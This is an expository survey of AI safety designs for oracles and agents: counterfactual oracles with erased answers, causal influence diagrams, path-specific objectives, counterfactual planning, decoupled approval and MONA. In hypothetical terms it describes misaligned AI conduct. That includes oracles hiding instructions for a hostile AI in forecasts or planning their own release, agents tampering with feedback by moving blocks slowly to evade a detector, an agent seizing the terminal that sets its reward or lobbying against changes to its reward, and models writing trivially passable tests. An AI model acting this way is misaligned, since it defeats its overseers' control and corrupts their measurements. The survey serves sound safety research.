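The gap doesn't arise with weather forecasts, but it is a problem for an investor who wants to know a company's actual profit. In the example she could correct the forecast because she knows the formula, but nobody has such a formula for a real market.

Someone deciding whether to act often needs to know what would happen if nobody read the Oracle's answer. Suppose a health ministry asks how many people will catch measles next winter, and the Oracle answers 10,000. The ministry vaccinates, and 500 people catch it. The forecast was far from the actual number, but the ministry had good reason to vaccinate because the Oracle had told it what would happen if it did nothing in response.

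The design also avoids having to choose among fixed points, such as the three self-fulfilling forecasts of a run on the newspaper's bank. A counterfactual oracle gives the chance of a run if savers saw no forecast. If that chance is 20%, the oracle answers 20%, and printing that figure lowers the chance to about 16%. If it is 70%, printing that figure raises the chance to about 72%. The printed forecast is slightly wrong as a result, but it was not selected for its effect on the bank.

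Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer "describes the wrong world". Anyone who asks the question knows they will read the answer, so the assumption that nobody reads it is false. Heitzig thinks people want an Oracle's answers to have influence, since they consult it to act on what they learn. The danger is in letting the Oracle choose among several self-fulfilling answers.

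Heitzig proposes that the Oracle report a set of values instead. The set must include what happens if the Oracle declines to answer and what happens if readers act on any part of the set they settle on. Heitzig proves that there is always a smallest such set, so the Oracle has no choice about which set to report. For simple questions about probabilities, and under a mild assumption about how readers react, the answer is the interval from the no-forecast baseline to the fixed point that repeated asking would reach.

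For the company, this would be the interval from 6 to 10.5. A reader who settles on 8 helps to bring about a profit of 9, which is inside the interval, so however readers interpret the answer, they don't prove it wrong. But the interval is wide, and an investor might prefer a single number with a known bias. Heitzig also acknowledges that it is hard to elicit sets with proper scoring rules, so designers couldn't simply reward an Oracle for giving the right interval.

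Heitzig's objection grows stronger as people come to depend on an Oracle. A commenter on *The germ of an idea* argued that an Oracle's predictions about a world that can't read them become less relevant the more the Oracle benefits humanity. If every shipping company plans its routes around the Oracle's forecasts, an erasure leaves them all without those forecasts, and the Oracle predicts the resulting confusion.

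### A version without rewards

The design doesn't need a system that maximises anything. After a question from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, rebuilt it around a sequence predictor, a program that estimates the next item in a series of observations. In some rounds the system erases the program's prediction and adds a special marker, e, to the history h. The program always predicts the next observation, x, on the assumption that the marker comes first, whether or not it does. If erased predictions don't leak out, then for any two predictions p and p′

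P(x | h, e, p) = P(x | h, e, p′)

This is the same independence as before, stated for whole distributions. Armstrong points out that the result is easier to interpret than an ordinary prediction, because the marker removes the loop between the prediction and the outcome. Without the marker, the program has to find a fixed point, and only someone who understands the world very well could say where that might be.

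The difference between the two predictions also measures how much influence a forecast could have. For the company, the predictions would be 10.5 and 6. But the program has to search for a self-fulfilling forecast to calculate the 10.5, so users would be safer seeing only the size of the difference.

To train such a predictor, engineers hide a small random share of its answers until the outcome is known, and update the model using only those answers. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes this as ordinary supervised learning with a few extra conditions. The Oracle must have no influence on the correct answers used in training, learning must never stop, and the training cases must be chosen at random.

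The timing of that last step matters because a system that can't predict the choice can't behave well in training cases and badly in the others. Christiano had proposed a similar scheme for human oversight, and in his *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* the system answers before anyone decides whether to use the case for training. Training on old records doesn't offer this protection, because a capable system could recognise a question about last year's prices as practice. Old records also predate the Oracle, while the hidden cases come from a world where people use it every day.

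### Asking again, or asking somebody else

If an answer is erased, the bank will want to ask for a replacement, but Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. The bank wants to know E[F | E₁, E₂], the expected price if nobody reads either answer. But if the Oracle predicts that the bank will ask again, it will report E[F | E₁], which includes the replacement's effect on the price.

The company example shows how much this matters, although Armstrong and O'Rourke did not calculate this case. Suppose that after every erasure people ask a fresh Oracle the same question once, and it answers 6. That answer almost certainly becomes public, so the profit is almost certainly 7.8. If there is a 1% chance that the system erases the replacement too, the best original answer is about 7.78. If people instead keep asking until they get an answer, somebody will always read a forecast like each Oracle's own, so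 the only consistent answer is 10.5 and the erasures achieve nothing.

A ban on repeated questions would be hard to enforce. Rubi and Johannes expect people to rephrase a question or split it into parts, and the answer to one question can reveal the answer to another. If the Oracle forecasts the same share every month, investors still know May's forecast after June's is erased.

A reader commenting on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's forum announcement of the design, suggested that the Oracle should instead assume that nobody will read any of its future answers, which would let people ask again as often as they liked. Armstrong replied that if ε is the chance of one erasure, the chance of n erasures in a row is εⁿ, and the Oracle would be describing a world full of very frustrated users. If ε is 1%, the chance of three in a row is one in a million. Armstrong preferred to make erasures rarer, so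 that people could tolerate them more easily.

Oracles with different owners cause the same trouble even if each owner asks only once. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual Oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each Oracle answers as if nobody will read its own forecast, but it takes into account that people will read the other one.

The formula from the experiment shows where this leads, though the following figures are an extension of the example and not a result from the paper. Suppose several Oracles forecast the same company's profit one after another, and the public acts on the latest forecast it has seen. Oracle A answers 6. Oracle B assumes that nobody will read its own answer but that everyone has read A's, so it answers 7.8. The rest follow in the same way:

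| Oracle | Latest forecast the public has seen | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | 6 |
| B | 6 | 7.8 |
| C | 7.8 | 8.88 |
| D | 8.88 | 9.53 |
| Many more | close to 10.5 | close to 10.5 |

If two Oracles answer at the same time and can predict each other, both immediately answer 10.5, since that is the only pair of answers in which each correctly predicts the other's effect. Neither has any incentive to steer the company, but they still produce the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was supposed to prevent. In a case like the bank run, they could both predict the panic.

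A commenter on Wei Dai's post described how this would happen in training. When an Oracle's answer is hidden, that answer can't influence the outcome, but its rivals' answers still can, so the Oracles learn from one another's effects. The commenter suggested having all the Oracles use the same random number generator, so that their answers are hidden at the same time. In the example, all of them would then answer 6. With separate generators, two Oracles that each hide 1% of their answers would hide both only once in 10,000 times. But competing companies would have to agree to share a generator and keep to the agreement.

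### Questions the scorer can mark

The scorer has to work without human help, so the question must be about something it can measure. People may still have to act to produce the measurement. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if people test the treatment after an erasure. Otherwise the scorer has nothing to compare the answer with, and the Oracle has no incentive to answer well when people do read it.

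In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask Oracles. The announcement, *Contest*, shows how a promise can make a hard question scorable. Suppose a foundation wants to know which of a million possible AI safety projects to fund. It promises that if an erasure happens, it will fund two randomly chosen teams for a year and compare them. It then asks the Oracle which team would most consistently beat a random rival. The Oracle has to consider every team because it can't know which two the foundation would draw. The foundation must be willing to spend a year's funding on two random teams whenever an erasure happens.

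One entrant in the contest suggested asking for the best posts that would appear on a research forum over some future period if nobody saw the Oracle's answer. If the answer was erased, a machine-learning model would compare the predicted posts with the real ones. If it wasn't, readers would get early access to research that should resemble what people would have written anyway. Another entrant proposed that after an erasure a person should answer the question, with the Oracle's help on smaller questions, so that the Oracle learns to predict the answer a person would reach with help and careful thought. A commenter worried that the Oracle might slant its answers to the smaller questions to make the main one easier to predict. Christiano saw no reason for it to do this if it tries to do well only on the question in front of it.

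### Learning from one case in a hundred

If a bank asks its Oracle one question every working day and loses 1% of the answers to erasure, the Oracle will get two or three results to learn from each year, each three months late. Rubi and Johannes say the main drawbacks of this training are that it is expensive and slow, and that the Oracle ignores the information in the other 99% of cases. More frequent erasures would speed up learning, but the bank would lose more of the answers it paid for.

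Armstrong and O'Rourke allow many questions in the same episode, with the scores added together:

R = I_E × (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ))

If the bank also asks about 500 other companies, one erasure provides 501 lessons, and the bank loses only one answer it needed. Engineers could also train the model on old records before it starts work and reserve the hidden cases for corrections. Wei Dai includes continual learning in the design for a related reason, so that the Oracle can adjust when the world changes. But he warns that a system built with current methods might perform very badly while adjusting, possibly in a harmful way. With only a few lessons a year, adjusting could take a long time.

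### Tampering with the scorer

The scorer still processes an erased answer, even though no person reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that nobody can manipulate the scorer. That is reasonable when the answer is a price, because the scorer only has to subtract one number from another and square the result. Answers that can express more, such as a page of text, need a more complicated scorer, and there are more ways to fool it. The entrant who proposed predicting forum posts admitted that an Oracle might write text that attacks the model measuring similarity, and that the designers would then have to fall back on a simpler measure.

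Wei Dai originally thought that isolating the answer in protected memory and using a simple measure of distance would rule out cheating. The researcher Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the Oracle, so making the scorer hard to hack raises the same difficulties as keeping a clever AI locked in a box, and the system would still be looking for a way out. The discussion that followed led to a stricter requirement that the trained system minimise the distance between its answer and the real outcome while ignoring any chance of changing the outcome to suit the answer. Wei Dai added a note to the post saying he had changed his mind.

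The Oracle must also care only about the current episode. A reader of *Oracle paper* described an Oracle that answers every question with the same plan for its own release. Eventually an answer is not erased, somebody reads the plan, and the freed Oracle can collect as much reward as it likes. Armstrong answered that the reward covers a single episode, which ends before anyone reads the plan, and that designers can define and train the Oracle accordingly. The reader replied that this assumes the AI will "play nice". The reward as Armstrong and O'Rourke define it gives the Oracle no incentive to escape, but the erasures would not protect against an Oracle that had somehow come to care about later episodes. Rubi and Johannes add that such an Oracle could distort its forecasts about the world where its answers go unread to get easier questions in the real one.

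### Messages from other AIs

In the share example, the Oracle predicts three months of a world where its forecast stayed secret, and another AI might do a great deal in that world in that time.

The simplest danger can arise even if the Oracle is honest. One contest entrant suggested asking it to predict a message that its user would write a week later, which could include scientific papers or the locations of disasters. If a hostile AI took control during that week, it might write the message itself. An accurate prediction would then show the user that AI's message before the AI had taken control. The same could happen with predicted forum posts, and the response to that concern was to use a private forum where outsiders could not post.

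More strangely, the hostile AI might reward the Oracle for helping it. Suppose it gains control of the stock market and finds the erased forecast in storage. It could set the share price to match the forecast exactly, but do so only if the forecast's last digits contain instructions for building the hostile AI. An Oracle that foresaw this would score best by including them. Nobody would see the instructions after an erasure, but the Oracle gives the same answer in the 99% of cases when people do. The independence condition fails because the price depends on the answer, even though no human has read it.

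The hostile AI gains nothing from this in its own world, where it is already in control. It would have to make a sacrifice there for the sake of a world in which the erasure never happened. Decision theorists call this "counterfactual mugging", and they disagree about whether a rational agent would make the sacrifice. The AI would also have to gain control before the forecast came due, and a share price can encode very few instructions. The risk seems remote for short numerical forecasts, but it is more serious for long texts about the distant future, which are also the answers people would most like to have.

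If Oracles' forecasting periods overlap, a message could pass backwards from one to the next and reach people decades before the AI that wrote it exists. As a partial remedy, the contest participants proposed that after an erasure, the owners of an Oracle that forecasts N days ahead stop using Oracles for N days and compensate their clients from an insurance fund. That leaves no further Oracle to pass a message along, but a hostile AI that arises within a single forecasting period can still send a message back one step.

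### Other worlds to ask about

A secret answer is one way to imagine a world without the Oracle's influence. Rubi and Johannes compare it with several others, which differ in how much we could learn from them about the real world and in whether anyone could train a system to describe them.

| What the Oracle assumes | How informative the answer is | Whether designers could train it |
|---|---|---|
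| Nobody reads this answer | Close to the real world, except where readers would react | Yes, by hiding random answers, though slowly |
| This Oracle doesn't exist | Close, but people may build or consult another one | Nobody knows how |
| No Oracle can exist | Limited, because the world would be very different | Nobody knows how |
| A simpler Oracle answers instead | Close, and includes a reaction to some forecast | Probably, by sometimes publishing the simpler forecast |

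If the Oracle merely doesn't exist, the people who wanted its answer still want one. Rubi and Johannes point out that the fact that someone asked the question is strong evidence of this. The Oracle therefore predicts that people will build a replacement, which will receive the same question and make the same prediction. This chain can end in a fixed point, just as it did with several competing Oracles.

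A world where no Oracle is possible has no such chain. Forecasts of that world might include useful research on AI safety, but they would be a poor guide to policies for delaying advanced AI, since it has no advanced AI to delay. Nobody can run experiments in that world to produce training data. It is also hard to say what the assumption should exclude, because people make self-fulfilling forecasts without any machine, as in an asset bubble.

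The simpler Oracle gives people a fixed forecast, which the designers choose, to read in place of the clever Oracle's answer. Engineers could probably train for this by publishing the simple forecast on random occasions and scoring the clever Oracle's hidden answer against the result. Suppose the simple forecast for the company's profit is 10. The profit would then be 10.2, so the clever Oracle answers 10.2, and when people read that answer the profit is 10.32. The error is only 0.12, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary counterfactual oracle, but it is this small because 10 happens to be near the fixed point. A simple forecast of 20 would produce an answer of 16.2 and an actual profit of 13.92. Whoever picks the simple forecast can therefore raise or lower the company's profit, and Rubi and Johannes warn against letting the Oracle influence that choice.

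Designers might also put the assumption that nobody will read the answer into the question instead of changing the training. In their 2025 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking a Predictor how probable an event is if the system deletes its answer immediately. This needs no erasures or waiting, but the Predictor must reason correctly about a situation it may never have observed. If the assumption contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer would be equally valid. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have a second copy of the system check whether revealing the answer could do harm. By 2026, they were relying mainly on how the Predictor is trained. They still took inspiration from earlier proposals for disconnecting an Oracle from the effects of its answers, but those proposals had started with a finished and possibly hostile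 system.

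## Causal conditions for having no incentive to influence

A compensated agent gains nothing by disarming the explosives, and a counterfactual oracle gains nothing by moving the share price. Causal influence diagrams make it easier to compare such designs. They are causal diagrams with two added kinds of node. A decision node, usually drawn as a square, stands for the agent's choice, and a utility node, usually drawn as a diamond, stands for what the agent maximises. An arrow into a decision node comes from something the agent knows when it chooses. All other arrows run from causes to effects.

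For the Oracle that forecasts the shipping share, the smallest useful diagram has four nodes. The answer is the decision and the score is the utility:

answer → readers' reaction → outcome → score

answer → score

The answer has its own arrow to the score because the scorer compares it with the outcome.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used these diagrams to define a control incentive. Start with an agent that makes its best decision. Then suppose that one variable, X, took the value it would have had after some other decision, d, while everything else still followed from the best one. If the agent's expected utility changes, it has a control incentive on X:

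E[U with X as it would be after d] ≠ E[U]

The two sides have to differ for every optimal policy, given what the agent has observed.

In the earlier share example, after a forecast of p, the share had a 0.3 + 0.5p probability of ending above 100 euros. The best-scoring forecast was 1, with an expected Brier loss of 0.20. Suppose investors bought only as much as they would after a forecast of 0.6, but the scorer still graded a forecast of 1. The share would then end above 100 euros with probability 0.6, and the expected loss would double to 0.40. The Oracle therefore has a control incentive on investors' purchases.

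Designers can often skip this calculation. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision, through X, to the utility. Readers' reactions and the outcome both lie on such a path. The Oracle would score better if excellent earnings made the share certain to rise, but the company's earnings are not on such a path because no arrow runs to them from the Oracle's answer. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) had deliberately excluded such cases in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. A chess program would always benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but that benefit can't explain the program's moves if it has no way to cause the resignation.

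If the diagram has no path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. If it has a path, some set of numbers would create an incentive, though perhaps not the real ones. Designers can therefore use the criterion to show that a design creates no incentive, but not to show that it does create one. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

### Which arrow each design removes

| Design | Missing arrow | What the system can still gain from |
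|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | Readers' reaction → outcome | Accuracy |
| Constant reward | Every arrow into the score | Nothing |
| Policy counterfactual | Actual event → reward | Whatever a default policy would have made rewarding |
| Counterfactual oracle | Actual outcome → score | Accuracy about a world where nobody reads the answer |
| Compensating reward | None | Everything except the compensated event |

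A compensating reward leaves every arrow in the causal influence diagram in place. The agent can still affect the event, and the event still affects the reward, but the compensation offsets that effect. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes trying to draw such designs as causal influence diagrams and finding that the compensation didn't show up in the graph's structure. The safety of these designs depends on getting the amount of compensation right, which isn't necessary when the arrow is missing.

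Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew the counterfactual oracle as a "twin network", which contains two copies of the world. For the share, it looks like this:

answer → readers' reaction → price if people read it

answer → score ← price if nobody reads it

The actual price and the price in the world where nobody reads the answer both depend on the company's earnings, the state of the economy and everything else that the answer can't affect. One path leads from the answer through its readers to the actual price, and it ends there because no arrow connects that price to the score. The only other path goes directly from the answer to the score, and the Oracle can raise its score along that path only by matching the price in the world where nobody reads the answer. The Oracle therefore no longer has an incentive to steer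 the actual price, although its answer affects that price as much as before.

In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues consider a news recommender that is rewarded for clicks. Its posts influence users' opinions, which influence their clicks, so it has a control incentive on opinions. The researchers suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. That model has to describe the user as they were before seeing the recommender's posts, for instance by learning how often people click on each post when they see it by itself. Otherwise, the effects of earlier posts would still influence the reward.

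### Holding one variable at its default

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalised this approach. It calls a variable "delicate" if it is hard to say which values would be good and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. Political beliefs are one example. Another is the market price of an asset, which may be illegal to influence deliberately.

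To protect a delicate variable Z, designers choose a default answer, ā. They then evaluate each possible answer a as if Z had the value it would have had after the default:

value of a = E[U with answer a, and Z as it would be after ā]

The system can still gain utility from its answer along every path that avoids Z. The path through Z contributes the same utility whatever the answer is, so the system gains nothing by using that path.

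Suppose the bank protects investors' purchases and chooses a default forecast of 0.4. After that forecast, the share would end above 100 with probability 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The scorer uses this probability for every answer, so an answer of p has expected loss 0.5(1 − p)² + 0.5p².

| Forecast | Ordinary expected loss | Expected loss with purchases held at the default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
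| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Exaggeration used to reduce the Oracle's loss but now doubles it, so the Oracle answers 0.5. When the bank publishes that forecast, investors buy a little more than they would have after the default, and the true probability becomes 0.55.

The answer depends on the default, ranging from 0.3 with a default of 0 to 0.8 with a default of 1. Only a default of 0.6, the fixed point, gives an answer that is still correct after people read it. For a single forecast, this works much like scoring an Oracle against a world where people read a simpler Oracle's answer, and whoever sets the default can likewise move the share price. The method is more useful when a system should respond to a delicate variable without trying to change it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point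 and a short path earns 10, but somebody is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent barges them into the river and collects 10 points. If the agent instead evaluates its options with the person's position held at "on the path", the short path appears to earn nothing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it evaluates its options from the person's new position.

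Farquhar and colleagues suggest basing the default on what would happen under a trusted policy, how the variable usually changes, or its present value. They prefer the trusted policy, but designers then need a simulation good enough to predict its results. When effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone can't measure how much of an effect follows each path, so designers also need a simulator or further assumptions.

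### Planning in an altered world

Holtman's counterfactual planning removes the causal arrow inside the agent's calculations. The agent learns a model of the real world and builds an altered copy, called the planning world. It works out the best action in the copy and carries out that action in reality.

In one example, people can use a terminal to replace an agent's reward function, which currently gives 1 point per paperclip. Each time step, the agent can either make 10 paperclips or type in a new function that gives 10^10000 points per step. If it plans with an accurate model, it takes over the terminal. Holtman points out that even a 1% chance of winning a fight with the people guarding the terminal would justify starting one. Holtman reroutes the arrows in the planning world so that the present reward function scores every future step. Typing in a new function then earns nothing, while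 making paperclips earns 10 points, so the agent makes paperclips. If people enter a new function themselves, the agent uses it from then on.

This agent makes the same decisions as an earlier design that used compensating rewards. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, tested that design in a car factory like the one in Holtman's 2019 paper. With compensation, the agent never lobbied to delay the change to its reward function. Without it, the agent lobbied at every level of lobbying power above zero, and at the two highest levels it prevented the change altogether. The diagram of the planning version shows why the agent doesn't lobby.

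Holtman also designed an Oracle whose planning world always shows readers a blank screen. The bank still receives every answer, as it does when Bengio and colleagues ask a Predictor to assume that its answer is deleted, but the Oracle has to predict reactions to a blank screen without ever having observed them. Holtman suggests that it could learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which would have told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would.

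Removing one path can leave others. Holtman calls an incentive "direct" if it comes from the path that the designers removed and "indirect" if it comes from another. For example, an agent that makes paperclips might threaten people to get their help. Its threats would work better if it first blocked access to its stop button, so it would have a reason to control the button even though pressing it has no effect in the planning world. The agent might also want the terminal's metal for paperclips, as in Carey's scrap-value case.

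### Scoring an answer that the system did not give

Decoupled approval separates the action that affects the world from the action that receives a score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, studied agents that can interfere with their own feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating.

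Suppose a supervisor gives an honest action 1 point and tampering 0, but tampering adds 5 points to whatever rating the system records. Under ordinary training, tampering scores 5 and honesty scores 1. Under decoupled approval, when an agent that tampers half the time asks about the honest action, the recorded rating is 1 or 6, depending on whether it tampers, and averages 3.5. When it asks about tampering, the rating is 0 or 5 and averages 2.5. The extra points raise both averages equally, so honesty still averages 1 point more than tampering, and training makes the agent more honest.

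The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D room where agents collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks recorded the agent's feedback, so the agent could change its feedback by pushing a block. The researchers tried decoupling with policy gradients and with Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
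| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval with Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval with Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval with policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval with policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent couldn't reach | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent whose feedback was out of its reach still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, and the better of the two decoupled agents disturbed them no more often. But most of the improvement came from using approval, which rewards each action separately, so agents stopped creating opportunities to tamper later. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, and human supervisors would be less reliable. The detector failed because the agent learned to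 move the blocks a little at a time without setting it off.

The guarantee holds only if tampering changes every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, since an action might raise only the ratings of actions like itself. Forecasts also violate it, because a rise in the share price improves the scores of high forecasts and worsens those of low ones.

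In the share example, a bank that used the method anyway would draw two forecasts from the Oracle, publish one and score the other against the resulting price. The scored forecast can't move the price, so the Oracle has no incentive to exaggerate. But the published forecast comes from the same model, and the example suggests that training would settle where the model's forecasts match the results they help produce. That point is 0.6, the same self-fulfilling forecast that repeated retraining reaches.

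### Influence without an incentive

The definition of a control incentive excludes side effects. Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal policy might push a variable in the same direction even if the variable has no causal path to the utility. For example, an Oracle that honestly forecasts 0.5 still raises the chance of a high share price above the 0.3 that would follow a forecast of 0.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated recommender that Krueger and colleagues had designed. In the simulation, users grow more interested in the topics they see. With ordinary training, the recommender encouraged users to develop more predictable tastes. When training instead held preferences at a default, users' tastes changed more slowly and the recommendations remained about as accurate. But tastes still changed, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat.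 An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics, which strengthens their interest whether or not the system has an incentive to strengthen it.

Removing an incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the variable is what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens easily when someone presses the right spots but withstands clumsy or rough handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. They don't know how to prove that a variable is stable, although one bad result is enough to prove that it isn't.

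Side effects can also be systematic. Armstrong and Gorman (2021) criticised the recommender redesign in *Counterfactual control incentives*, and Farquhar and colleagues took up their point about variables that carry information about the utility. Suppose the articles that most interest a user, given their original views, are also the ones most likely to radicalise them. A recommender rewarded for the original user's predicted clicks will choose those articles. It may therefore radicalise users as reliably as a system with an incentive to do so, even though it has no such incentive itself.

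### What the criterion takes for granted

If designers overlook an arrow, the diagram looks the same as if they had successfully removed it. The twin network has no arrow from the answer to the price in the unread world, but a hostile AI that set that price to match the erased answer would add one. Farquhar and colleagues add that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables, and that some variables, such as people's beliefs, are hard to observe. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time.

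The criterion also describes an agent that optimises the utility in the diagram. Once engineers stop training a system, it may receive no more rewards, so Everitt and colleagues called its utility "a kind of fiction" in their 2019 paper. They still expected the system to behave as if it were maximising its training reward, and used the diagrams to predict that behaviour. But the feedback doesn't fully determine what a system learns to maximise. When Uesato and colleagues left one statistical correction out of decoupled Q-learning, tampering rose from 12% to 19% with the same feedback.

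*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also distinguishes incentives from intentions. An incentive depends on whether an optimal policy would benefit from controlling a variable, while an intention depends on why the agent chose its policy. The paper shows that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the diagram has the same kind of path that a control incentive needs. For a trained system, the absence of such a path rules out the intention only if the diagram includes the goals the system actually has.

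Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply the criterion to language models in *MONA*, a proposed method that trains a model on one step at a time. Each action earns an immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, and what actually happens later never affects that reward. They prove that the model has no control incentive on later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates one on all of them. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

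The overseer's approval still lies on a path to the reward, so a model can gain by misleading the overseer. An Oracle whose answers people rate would have the same incentive to influence its raters, even if nothing that happened afterwards could affect its score. The approval also has to be independent of the observed results. When the researchers let it depend on them, the model could again gain from a multi-step plan. They also warn that a model may follow such a plan without being rewarded for it if its developers have given it a "character" that favours multi-step plans.

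## Systems that take no account of their own influence

Designers can cut the path from an Oracle's answer to its score, or leave the path in place and build an Oracle that disregards it. Rubi and Johannes call such an Oracle "consequence-blind", and one that considers its influence "consequence-aware".

The two kinds of Oracle do different calculations. Let F be the outcome, o the forecast and S a proper scoring rule. A consequence-aware Oracle picks the o that maximises

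Σ P(F | do(o)) × S(F, o)

while a consequence-blind one picks the o that maximises

Σ P(F) × S(F, o)

In the second sum, the probabilities stay the same whatever the Oracle prints, so the scoring rule again guarantees that the best forecast is P(F) itself. In the share example, a forecast of p gives the share a 0.3 + 0.5p chance of ending above 100 euros, so an aware Oracle that minimises its Brier loss prints 1. A blind Oracle's forecast depends on where it gets P(F).

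### Real and imaginary worlds

Blindness is different from predicting a counterfactual world, such as one where nobody reads the answer. An Oracle can be blind or aware whether it describes that world or the actual one. Suppose investors who see no forecast behave as they would after a forecast of 0, so the share's chance in the unread world is 0.3.

| | Consequence-aware | Consequence-blind |
|---|---|---|
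| Predicts the real world | Prints 1, because investors will then buy and make a high price more likely | Makes a fixed guess about what investors will read, and prints the chance that follows from it |
| Predicts the unread world | Works out 0.3, but prints 0.4 to please a client | Prints 0.3 |

The aware Oracle that predicts a world where no one reads its prediction is the least obvious of the four. Rubi and Johannes compare it to a person whose friends ask whether Harry Potter would beat Superman. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may pick an answer to impress the friends.

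An Oracle might also gain something inside the imaginary world. The hostile AI there sets the share price to match an erased forecast if the forecast contains its instructions, which would reward an Oracle even if the Oracle ignored the real world completely. Rubi and Johannes conclude that predicting a counterfactual world makes an Oracle safer only to the extent that it makes the Oracle blind.

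They use "blind" in two senses, though. Sometimes it means that the Oracle doesn't know its prediction will influence anything, and sometimes that the Oracle may know this but doesn't use the knowledge when it chooses its prediction. The expert witness who sets aside the thought of prison is blind only in the second sense. A counterfactual oracle is also blind only in that sense if it knows people will almost certainly read its answer and still answers as if they won't.

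### Ignoring other agents

Rubi and Johannes equate blindness with following what they call a "lonely" causal decision theory. Causal decision theory ranks actions only by what they would cause, not by what they are evidence for. If two copies of an Oracle run the same program, a forecast by one is strong evidence about the other's forecast but doesn't cause it, so a causal reasoner leaves the other copy out of its calculation.

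This isn't enough for blindness, because a forecast of 1 does cause investors to buy, so an ordinary causal reasoner would still print 1. The "lonely" part means the Oracle also ignores its effect on other agents. A forecast can move a share price only if somebody reads it and acts, so an Oracle that ignores everybody's reactions has no influence left to consider.

The weak point is the word "agents". Suppose a trading program automatically buys the share whenever the forecast is above 0.5. If the Oracle treats the program as machinery rather than an agent, it can still take account of the purchases and choose its forecast to trigger them. Designers would have to specify which parts of the world count as agents, and many modern markets contain more programs than people.

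### An Oracle that finds itself in the world

An instruction to ignore "the effects of this answer" would not cover some kinds of influence. The Oracle's June forecast might help its May forecast come true, and will also affect which questions clients ask in July. A copy of the Oracle at another bank will probably print whatever this one prints. Competing systems with similar training may match it almost as closely, even though the systems don't communicate.

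The fixed guess in P(F) is a harder problem. To forecast the real price, a blind Oracle has to estimate what investors will read. If it guesses that some system will publish a forecast of 0.4, it prints 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. But a capable Oracle may know which bank publishes the forecasts, what hardware the bank uses and how the bank trained its system, so it could work out what that system will print instead of guessing.

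That system is the Oracle itself, although the Oracle may not identify it as such. To predict the "other" system, it has to predict what that system predicts about a further system, and so on. The chain is consistent only at 0.6, the self-fulfilling forecast, so the Oracle arrives at a fixed point without choosing a number for its effect on the price. Rubi and Johannes think this may be safer than letting an Oracle that takes account of its influence choose, because the result isn't selected to serve a goal. They still find it worrying, since nobody knows which fixed point the Oracle would reach when there are several, as in the bank run.

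Designers could stop the chain by replacing every reference to the Oracle's predictions with a fixed assumption about what they will be, or with a simpler oracle's forecast. If the fixed assumption is 0.4, the Oracle prints 0.5. This only works if the designers find every reference. Suppose half of the investors' reaction comes from a newspaper column that paraphrases the Oracle without naming it. The Oracle then solves p = 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25p and prints about 0.53, a third of the way from 0.5 back to the fixed point of 0.6.

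### What a lack of self-knowledge costs

An Oracle that doesn't know it exists can't choose answers for their effects. Rubi and Johannes prefer this kind of Oracle where possible, but they doubt that anyone could reliably produce one. Engineers would have to find and remove the part of the model that represents the system itself, or censor the training data so thoroughly that the model couldn't infer its own existence. It might be able to infer this just from knowing that machines can make predictions.

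In 2025, Bengio and colleagues made a similar proposal for the Scientist AI. To counter doubts about a hidden agent inside the system, they suggested asking the system for predictions about a simulated world where it "either does not exist or does not affect the rest of the world".

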